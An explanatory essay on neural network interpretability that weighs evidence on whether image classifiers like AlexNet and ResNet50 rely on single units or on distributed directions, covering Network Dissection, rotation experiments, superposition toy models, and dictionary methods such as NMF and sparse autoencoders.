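# Do Image Classifiers Rely on Single Units or on Distributed Features, and What Does Reliance Show About Interpretability?

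## Units, directions and the three questions that are easily confused

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of example pictures, so nobody has to write rules for recognising a dog. The trained network is accurate, but it is hard to tell how it reaches its answers. Interpretability research tries to work out which visual patterns the network responds to and which of them decide its answers. Researchers must first choose whether to examine the network's smallest parts one at a time or look for patterns that many parts carry jointly, and two accounts of the same decision may differ only because of that choice.

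### From pixels to a logit

Most of the experiments on this question use convolutional networks, which process an image in a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input, and at each position it multiplies the input values by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The resulting map of sums is called a channel. Most layers then apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input.

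A unit is one neuron or one channel of a layer. If a layer has p units, its response to a picture is a list of p numbers, the activation vector a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₚ). This list is a point in a space with p axes, one for each unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and the activation along a direction d is the sum d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₚaₚ. For example, if a layer of three units has activations (2, 0, 1), its activation along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight.

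The network's last step produces one score for each category, the logit, and a fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit is usually a weighted sum of the final layer's activations:

logit = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₚaₚ

Each category has its own weights w and constant b. With activations (2, 0, 1), weights (1.5, −1, 0) and b = 0, the logit is 3, all of it from the first unit. The third unit is active but doesn't affect the logit, because its weight is 0.

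A basis is a set of directions in which one describes the activation vector. The neuron basis uses the layer's own axes. A dictionary basis uses directions that an algorithm has found by rewriting the activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. (The word is a little loose, since a dictionary may hold more or fewer directions than the layer has units.)

Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard research version has 1,000 categories. ResNet50 is a 50-layer convolutional network in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past it and add it to a later layer's output. VGG16 is an older 16-layer network without these shortcuts. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports ImageNet accuracies of 76% for ResNet50 and 72% for VGG16.

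### Four objects in three codes

Suppose a layer has to distinguish a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and every picture shows exactly one of the four. Here are three codes that would work.

| Object | Local code, 4 units | Dense distributed code, 2 units | Sparse distributed code, 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| wolf | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
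| car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| truck | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |

In the local code, each object has its own unit. The dense code uses the fewest units, because two binary units have four settings, but its units are hard to interpret. Unit 1 happens to be on for animals, while unit 2 is on for dogs and cars. In the sparse code, each object turns on two of the six units. The dog and the wolf share unit 2, and the car and the truck share unit 5. If there were more objects to encode, the other units would be shared too.

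The codes fail in different ways when we hold one unit at zero and decode with a rule fixed in advance. The rule names the object whose code in the table differs from the observed activations in the fewest places.

Removing unit 1 from the local code turns the dog's code into 0 0 0 0, which is equally far from all four codes, so the dog can no longer be identified. The other objects are unaffected. Removing unit 2 from the dense code gives the dog the wolf's code and the car the truck's, so the code can only distinguish animals from vehicles. Removing a unit does less damage to the sparse code. Without unit 2, the dog and the wolf each lose half their pattern, but each is still closest to its own entry, so the rule still classifies both correctly. Without unit 1, the dog's remaining pattern is exactly halfway between the entries for dog and wolf, so the dog can only be mistaken for the wolf.

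Distributed codes are not necessarily safer than local ones. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, point out that if a fifth of the units drop out at random, a fully distributed code always loses a fifth of its information, while a local code has a one-in-five chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, and duplicate units would protect the local code further.

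Two of these terms are easy to misread, a problem that *Local versus distributed* (2005) found in the whole terminology. "Local" refers to the number of units that carry a pattern, not to where the pattern appears in the picture. A trained layer's code is "sparse" when any one picture activates only a few of the many patterns the layer can represent, even if each of those patterns occupies many units.

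### Encoded, relied on, understandable

In the damaged local code, 0 0 0 0 still differs from the other three activation vectors. A decoding rule fitted after the damage would map it to "dog", but the old rule cannot. So even in this toy example, a layer can contain information that a particular decision does not use.

A layer encodes a piece of information if some rule can recover it from the activations. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations while the network's weights stay fixed. A probe can succeed even if the network has no unit for the information and never uses it. In the intact local code, adding units 1 and 2 separates animals from vehicles perfectly, although no unit stands for "animal" and later layers need not compute that sum. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, makes the same point about a code for coloured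 shapes, where a probe would find "red" although the code has no feature for it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) even recovered the colour of objects perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50, which had not learned to use colour.

A classifier relies on a unit or direction to the extent that the output depends on it. Researchers measure this by intervening on the unit or direction, for instance by ablation (removing its contribution and recording the change), or by calculating how steeply the logit responds to it. High activation is not enough to show reliance. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) divided ResNet-50's output among its hidden neurons and compared each neuron's share with its activation. Under several ways of calculating the shares, the contributions came from fewer places in the image than the activations did,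 so much of the activation for a given image adds little to the output.

The third question is whether a person can understand a feature, which concerns people as much as networks. In the usual test, someone looks at the pictures that activate a unit or direction most strongly and tries to recognise what the pictures have in common. This measures visual coherence, not the feature's effect on the logit.

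Photographs with misleading backgrounds show that these questions can have different answers. Suppose that most training pictures of a certain bird show it over water. The object and the background both help to predict the label, and a network may learn features for both. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that trained networks had good features for the object, but the final layer could put heavy weight on the background, and the network then failed on unusual pictures where the background did not match the object. The remedy was to retrain only the final layer, which changed w and b in the formula above but left every activation as it was. The retrained network relied mainly on the foreground. The same layer, with the same activations, can therefore support two different patterns of reliance, and a person would have had no trouble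 understanding "water" or "bird" in either case.

ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet shows a similar gap. Its decisions favour texture over shape, yet *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used probes to decode an object's shape from one of the network's late layers with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for texture.

Features that a classifier relies on to a similar degree can also differ in how easily people understand them. In the 2026 revision of their study, Colin and colleagues paired single units of ResNet50 with dictionary elements from the same layers and found no significant difference in how much the logit depended on them. People still recognised the common pattern more reliably for the dictionary elements.

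### Grandmother cells and connectionists

Neuroscientists debated local and distributed codes before machine learning researchers did. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, each of which responds to one familiar thing, such as a particular face. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin, who did not know of Konorski's proposal, told his students at MIT a made-up story about a surgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother and removes them all. Afterwards the patient remembers the mother's dress and the blintzes she cooked, but not the mother herself. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells, which is where the term "grandmother cell" comes from. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints the story. It describes a deletion experiment on a local code, and the result is the one the table predicts.

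Real neurons have turned out to be less selective than grandmother cells would be. Gross and his colleagues found neurons in the monkey's temporal cortex that fire selectively to faces, and many took these for grandmother cells. But Gross notes that even the most selective of them usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of other faces, which suggests that a group of cells represents each face. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* recounts a discovery that revived the debate, in which researchers recording from awake patients found a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But the patient saw only about 100 images, and Gale and colleagues cite an estimate that between 50 and 150 other images would also have activated the neuron.

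There is even less evidence about what such cells do for recognition. The survey in *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) found no reported case of a person losing the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, and counted this against the idea that grandmother cells have any causal role. This is evidence against each object having one irreplaceable cell, but weaker evidence against each having many duplicate cells, since losing a few of them might go unnoticed.

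Connectionism, the research programme that modelled the mind with networks of simple computing elements, took up the contrast in the 1980s. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, supplied the definitions still in use. A local representation has one element for each entity, while a distributed one represents each entity as a pattern over many elements, each of which helps represent many entities. Their main argument for distributed representations was efficiency. If each of n units is active whenever a feature falls inside its own zone of radius r in a k-dimensional space, the accuracy with which the units together locate the feature is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit alone becomes less precise. The gain holds only while few features are present at once, because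 the patterns for crowded features blur together.

Hinton and colleagues also deleted units from a small network that they had trained to link 20 three-letter words to made-up meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests. The removal typically made errors slightly more frequent for several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word.

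Later work showed that training does not always yield such codes. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes a 2005 study by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, who trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem and removed the units one at a time. Removing a more local unit caused a more severe and specific deficit. Gale and colleagues then trained small networks to sort artificial patterns into ten classes and counted the hidden units whose activations for one class never overlapped with those for the others. Usually up to 10% of the hidden units met this criterion. The count fell sharply when the output layer had one unit per class, as in image classifiers, so the result does not carry over to ResNet50 without further evidence.

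### The dispute

Bau (2024) writes in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that some individual neurons in visual classifiers seem to encode specific concepts, while many others have no clear meaning. Researchers disagree about which kind to treat as typical.

One view is that individual units are the network's real working parts. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Network Dissection* (2017), which randomly rotated a layer's axes so that each new axis mixed many units. The new axes matched human concepts less well than the original ones. If the units were arbitrary, the rotation should have made no difference. The opposing view is that units are "not the natural unit of interpretability", as Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* puts it. Its supporters point out that a concept commonly involves several neurons, each of which may also be involved in other concepts. *Making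 Sense of CNNs* (2020) presents this finding alongside the rotation result. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more patterns than it has units, and dictionary learning is used to look for the directions that represent them.

The two sides disagree about what the logit depends on when a classifier labels a picture "dog". One side says it depends on particular units, each with its own pattern. The other says it depends on directions that run across many units, and that a single unit is an arbitrary mix of several directions. The rotation experiment does not settle this, because it measured what people can name and did not measure the logit.

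## The case for single units

The case for single units rests on the claim that training makes individual units respond to recognisable visual patterns, so a researcher can go through a layer unit by unit and list what each one responds to. In an early example, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained convolutional networks to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. They found units that seemed to respond to particular objects, such as lamps, although the networks had not been taught to recognise objects. They reasoned that because scenes are made of objects, a network that learns to tell scenes apart also learns to detect the objects in them.

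### Random directions that looked just as good

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already raised an objection in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They agreed that the pictures that activate a unit most strongly often share a visible pattern, but doubted that the pattern had anything to do with the unit. To test this, they ranked held-out pictures by activation along a random direction instead of a single unit.

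Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in activation space. They used a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012. In the MNIST network, the top images for one unit were nearly all 2s, and so were the top images for one random direction. In AlexNet, the top photographs for a random direction also looked related to one another. Szegedy and colleagues reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" and concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole.

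If Szegedy and colleagues were right, Zhou and colleagues' lamp unit would be nothing special, because the top-ranked images for almost any direction would share something nameable. But Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no score, so they could easily have missed a difference of degree between single units and other directions. They also looked only at the top-ranked images, and they acknowledged that this does not explain how a direction behaves on all other images.

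### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

In 2017, *Network Dissection* replaced judgement by eye with a count of the units that match a concept, which required an automatic test for a match. The researchers assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They then scored each unit as follows.

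1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. For each image, enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keep the area above the threshold. This area is the unit's mask.
3. Compare the masks with the labelled area of each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that lie in both areas, summed over the images, divided by the number that lie in at least one of them.
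4. If the best score exceeds 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

The result for a layer is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten units that all match "dog" add only one.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the labelled buses cover 1,500, and the two areas share 100. The union is then 2,400 pixels and the score is 100/2,400, or about 0.042. The unit counts as a bus detector although nine-tenths of its mask area lies on something else. But the strict activation threshold keeps all scores low. A mask that covers about 0.5% of the pixels can score at most about 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them, even if the mask lies entirely within the concept. The researchers found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the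 interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

### Turning the axes

The researchers could now test Szegedy and colleagues' claim that random directions are as meaningful as units. They used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. They replaced the layer's activation vector a with r = Qa, where Q is a random rotation of the 256-dimensional space. Each entry of r is the activation along a random direction, so this repeats Szegedy and colleagues' comparison for 256 directions at once. If the claim is right, the rotation may change which concepts appear, but their number should stay about the same.

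The rotated axes had detectors for 80% fewer concepts than the units did. The researchers also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers Q^α that run from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1, and the number of concepts with detectors fell as the rotation grew. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), reports ten repeats of the full rotation on each of two further AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both networks lost many of their detectors. The scene network lost more, but it also started with more.

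The journal version also helps explain what Szegedy and colleagues had seen. For the concept "head", the images that most activated the best rotated axis looked perfectly consistent, but the axis had a lower IoU over the whole of Broden than the best unit did. The images that activate a direction most strongly can look consistent even when those that activate it less strongly are much more mixed.

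None of this happened because the rotation destroyed information. Take a layer with two units, one for wheels and one for fur, and turn its axes by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and r₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2

A picture with wheels only, a = (1, 0), becomes (0.71, −0.71), and a picture with fur only, a = (0, 1), becomes (0.71, 0.71). The first new axis responds equally to wheels and fur, so it matches neither concept. Yet r still determines the old activations exactly, since a₁ = (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and a₂ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2. The same holds with 256 units. If g is all the later layers and Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, a network that applies Qᵀ to r and then applies g gives the same output as before, because g(Qᵀr) = g(a).

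Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked that a network can also learn from the rotated values. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The rotated layer was about as useful for classification as the original, but far fewer of its axes matched a labelled concept. This contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' claim, at least in its general form.

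Defenders of units can add that what the units respond to depends on what the network had to learn. *Network Dissection* found almost no colour detectors in a network that took black-and-white pictures as input and learned to colour them. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, one unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, though just over half of the 256 units in its layer kept their concept throughout. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, however, markedly reduced the number of concepts with a detector. The researchers suspected that it helps the network rotate its axes as it learns.

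### Why a ReLU can make the unit axes special

The rotation test showed that the unit axes of AlexNet are unusual, but not why training should favour them. The usual explanation starts from the activation function. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers, as the simplest case, a two-layer network without one. Its output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. If W₁ is replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Qᵀ, where Q is a rotation, the two rotations cancel and the output stays the same for every picture, so nothing in the computation favours one set of axes over another.

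A ReLU between the two layers breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately, setting negative values to zero. With the units for wheels and fur, a picture with strong wheels is (2, 0) and a picture with some of each is (1, 1). Neither vector contains a negative number, so the ReLU leaves both unchanged and the next layer receives two different vectors. On the axes turned by 45 degrees, the same pictures are (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 0). The ReLU changes the first to (1.41, 0), making the two identical, so no later layer can recover the difference.

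(This doesn't contradict the rotation test. There the researchers rotated activations that the layer had already computed, and no ReLU acted on them before the next set of weights could undo the rotation.)

A layer that gives each pattern its own unit avoids this kind of loss. A layer could also preserve the negative part by using a third unit for −r₂, but units are limited. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, meaning that the network benefits when features align with them. The same paper warns that features often fail to align, for example under superposition. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests whether a trained network's activations cluster around the axes that its activation function singles out, and allows for the opposite result, in which activations systematically avoid those axes. The ReLU argument therefore gives a reason to expect meaningful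 units, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given layer has them.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each network was trained to classify the pictures while making one of its layers either as similar or as dissimilar as possible to the same layer in a reference network. For every layer, the networks trained to match the reference's axes classified more accurately than those trained to avoid them, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. This fits the idea that some axes are better for the task than others. It is weaker evidence about the ReLU itself, since the experiment compared training goals, not activation functions. The similarity measure also depended on both the layer's overall geometry and its individual units,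 so the networks trained to be dissimilar may have lost accuracy for reasons unrelated to their axes.

### Evidence that does not depend on labels

*Network Dissection* could find only the concepts in Broden, and a sceptic might attribute its matches to luck or to the choice of concepts. More recent work compares networks with one another instead of using a list of concepts. Two separately trained networks may hold the same information, but if their axes were arbitrary, we would have no reason to expect a unit in one to behave like a unit in the other.

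Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that the axes defined by single units were consistent between networks with different architectures and training goals, between the brains of different individuals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report practical advantages of these axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage.

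Their test resembles the one in *Network Dissection* but uses a second network in place of the labels. For each unit of the second network, the researcher finds the unit of the first whose responses correlate with it most strongly, then measures the pair's correlation on held-out stimuli. The researcher then rotates the first network's axes and repeats the matching. Rotation preserves every distance between stimuli, so if the correlation drops, the original axes must have mattered.

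de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied this test to 12 language models and added a useful third condition. Besides the models' own axes and random ones, they searched for the rotation that gave the best match of all. Comparing one model with each of the others, they found an average correlation of 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in every pair. The best rotation did far better than either, which is why they call the axes only "partially canonical". In convolutional vision networks, they note, Khosla and colleagues found the original axes much closer to the best rotation. The case for units is thus a good deal stronger for image classifiers than for language models.

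The language-model result also complicates the ReLU explanation. de Varda and colleagues measured the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. No function acts on its units one at a time, yet its axes still had an advantage over random ones. That advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training, so the models must have learned most of it. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) looks for a more general cause in the task itself. The idea is that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it tend to end up alike, in some conditions down to their single units.

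An axis that recurs in many networks does not necessarily represent one nameable concept. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a unit can respond to several patterns and still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would. Evidence that unit axes are special is therefore compatible with many units being polysemantic. It also doesn't show that networks rely on those units, since two networks could share a unit that neither uses much.

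### Do object detectors detect objects?

Another objection concerns how good units are in absolute terms, even if they beat random directions. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that units had been labelled "object detectors" on the basis of too few images. Zhou and colleagues had originally judged units by precision, calling a unit a detector if more than three-quarters of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same object. Gale and colleagues instead recorded how thousands of AlexNet's units responded to all 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly.

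One of these units is a worse detector of Monarch butterflies than its top 60 images suggest. Of those images, 59 are Monarchs, but the set contains 1,241 Monarch photographs, so a threshold strict enough to admit only the top 60 misses 95% of them. The unit isn't active at all for 72 of the Monarch photographs. Lowering the threshold admits more Monarchs but also many other images. At the threshold that best balances hits and false alarms, according to Gale and colleagues, more than 99% of the images admitted are not Monarchs.

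No unit in the hidden layers did well on both counts. Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class does. A grandmother cell would score 100%, but the best unit they found scored 8%. They then examined three units that had the highest *Network Dissection* scores for "bus" in VGG16 and in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. On average, buses activated these units more than other pictures did, but none met the three-quarters criterion, and one had no buses among the 60 images that activated it most.

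These figures are strong evidence against naming a unit after its top images. They are weaker evidence against the rotation test, which compared units with random directions on the same scale, because Gale and colleagues measured only units. A random direction might have produced even more false alarms, and by the IoU count it would usually match no concept.

Some of the false alarms also occur because the class is rare. Monarchs make up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs, so if a unit responded to every Monarch and just 10% of the other pictures, the false alarms would still outnumber the Monarchs by about 58 to 1. The bus results are also hard to compare, because *Network Dissection* measures whether a unit's mask covers the pixels of a bus, whereas Gale and colleagues tested whether the photograph belongs to one of ImageNet's three bus classes. If a unit responded to a bus in the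 background of a photograph that ImageNet labels as something else, the second test would count this as an error.

Gale and colleagues concede that the remaining dispute is partly about the word "detector", which they think implies more than 8%. They suggest that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is merely more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. A defender of units can accept that description. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) argues that units matter because the network breaks the recognition of a scene down into several visual concepts, each important to that scene. On this view, no single unit has to identify the class, and a feature only loosely tied to butterflies can still be part of how the network recognises them. Gale and colleagues themselves cite *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*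 (2018), in which removing the most selective units tended to hurt accuracy on the matching class more than on the others.

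## The case for distributed features

AlexNet had correctly classified every photograph in Gale and colleagues' test, yet no hidden unit came close to separating one class from the rest. Some combination of units must therefore distinguish the classes. Defenders of distributed features consider this normal. In their view, a layer represents patterns as directions over many units, and the images that most strongly activate a single unit show those patterns only partially and can sometimes mislead.

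The small number of channels in a layer is also evidence for distributed features. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) observe in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, while Broden alone labels 1,197 concepts. This evidence is only suggestive, since nobody knows how many of those concepts an ImageNet classifier needs.

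### One unit against a weighted sum

Fong and Vedaldi measured how much a concept gains from having more than one unit. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and they began with the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels. For each concept they first found the best single unit, much as *Network Dissection* had done, choosing it on one set of images and scoring it on another. They then let all the units in the layer vote:

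M = σ(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₚvₚ)

Here vₖ is 1 at positions where unit k is in the top 0.5% of its activations, and 0 elsewhere. The weights w are learned from labelled images. σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the concept counts as present at a position if M exceeds ½, which happens when the sum is positive. A second task was to predict only whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. For this they fitted a weighted sum of each unit's average activation, using 1,189 concepts.

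The table gives the share of concepts for which the fitted combination matched or beat the best single unit on held-out images.

| AlexNet convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A single unit is a special case of a combination of units, so the combination should score higher unless it overfits. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than the number of wins. For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high. On the pixel task, average scores rose two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them. Most of the losses seem to come from overfitting. In layer 5, the combination scored lower than the single unit on 133 concepts in the detection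 task, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training images.

"Distributed" here means dozens of units rather than the whole layer. Concept detection in layer 5 stopped improving at about 50 units for most kinds, and at about 15 for scenes. Performance at marking a concept's pixels peaked at 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

The combinations also worked on ordinary images, where single units often failed. In many images the best unit for "dog" marked none of the dog's pixels, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Gale and colleagues later found the same weakness in the Monarch unit. The fitted combination gave sensible outlines even for images near the bottom of its range of non-zero scores.

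Units were also shared among concepts. About 15% of the units in the first layer were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task. Some sharing was inevitable, though, because there were 682 concepts and only 64 units.

Because each concept now had its own list of weights, Fong and Vedaldi could compare concepts by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The nearest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine of 0.81. They also added and subtracted directions. The nearest concept to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", but this was a weak match, with a cosine of only 0.17.

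These results do not show that AlexNet relies on the fitted directions, which are in effect probes trained on labels. They also do not rule out a role for single units. For about 82% of the concepts in layer 5, the individual units' scores for the concept correlated significantly with their weights in the combination (counting negative weights as zero). A direction for "dog" therefore gives weight to largely the same units that *Network Dissection* would have labelled "dog", and adds others.

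### Three patterns in two units

One unit in AlexNet's layer 5 seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. These three concepts share a visible pattern, so a person could still describe the unit in a few words. Polysemantic units are harder to describe because they respond to unrelated patterns. According to the superposition hypothesis, such units arise because the network represents more patterns than it has units, so not every pattern can have its own unit.

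*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether a network would learn to do this. The researchers generated lists of feature values x, most of them zero, and trained a small network to squeeze each list into fewer units and then recover it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and Wᵀ reads out the features along the same directions. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by the importance the researchers had assigned it.

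When two units represent three equally common and equally important patterns, the best arrangement spaces the patterns' directions 120 degrees apart around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With b = 0, the network gives these results.

| Patterns present | Activations of the two units | Readout before the ReLU | Readout after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
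| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A pattern that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. Two patterns that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if the patterns seldom coincide. If each occurs independently in 5% of images, about 95% of the images that contain any pattern contain exactly one. If each occurs in half the images, the share is 43%.

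A network with two units, trained on five features that were usually active, stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had units.

The triangle can't occur in this form in a layer of ResNet50 after its ReLU, because the activations there are never negative. But two units can still represent three patterns, using the directions (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The first pattern alone gives readouts of 1, 0.71 and 0. If the next layer subtracts 0.71 from each before applying its own ReLU, only the first stays above zero, at 0.29, and later weights can scale it back up. The second and third patterns work in the same way. Unit 1 is polysemantic, since both the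 first and the second pattern activate it. The drawback is that when the first and third patterns occur together, the activations are (1, 1), and the second pattern has the strongest readout even though it isn't in the image.

Larger layers have much more room for distributed features. A layer with p units has only p perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with p. So a classifier could in principle store a very large number of rare patterns, with a little interference between them.

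That argument concerns what networks could gain, and it comes from artificial data. The same paper calls it "very unclear" what one can generalise from its small models to real networks. It also notes that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly correspond to single features such as curves, while such units seem to be rare in large language models. Superposition probably varies in degree across networks and layers.

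### Finding the directions without labels

If a classifier does use such directions, researchers need a way to find them without naming them in advance, as Fong and Vedaldi had to. Dictionary learning does this. One version, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), starts from a table A with one row for each image and one column for each unit, and looks for two smaller tables from which it can rebuild A:

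A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D

Each column of D is a dictionary element, with one weight per unit. Each row of Z holds an image's codes, which measure how much of each element the image contains. The algorithm adjusts both tables to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction.

For example, suppose a layer has three units and the dictionary has an element for wheels, (2, 1, 0), and one for fur, (0, 1, 2). An image with activations (4, 2, 0) has the codes 2 and 0, so it contains only wheels. An image with activations (2, 2, 2) has the codes 1 and 1, so it contains both wheels and fur. The middle unit is equally active in both images, so we need the codes to tell which patterns are present. Since the elements and codes have no negative entries, the elements can't cancel one another, and we can read the codes as the amount of each pattern in the image.

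Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, turned this into a method for explaining classifiers. It works as follows.

1. Collect images that the network assigns to one class, whether or not the network is right, since the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels.
2. Cut the images into crops, run the crops through the network and average each channel over all positions.
3. Factorise the resulting table, and look at the crops with the highest code for each element.
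4. If an element still looks like a mixture, take the 10% of crops with the highest codes for it and factorise their activations in an earlier layer.

For the class "chain saw", the method found elements that seemed to stand for two parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, and for a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. When a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", the two most influential elements were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. A patient researcher might have reached the same explanation by studying units, but the method produced it without a list of concepts.

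Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) pursue the same aim with a small neural network. From an activation vector a, the SAE computes codes f and then a reconstruction â:

f = ReLU(Ea + c) and â = Df + c′

Training adjusts the weights E and D and the constants c and c′ to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The second term penalises large codes and so pushes most of them to zero. Other versions keep the K largest codes and set the rest to zero. A trained SAE computes the codes for a new image in one step, whereas NMF has to solve a new fitting problem for each image. Unlike NMF, an SAE also allows its elements to have negative weights. Researchers usually give an SAE more elements than the layer has units, which makes it well suited to finding patterns in superposition.

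In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 elements on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. One element, from a network trained on images and text, responded to Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the tiled pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag.

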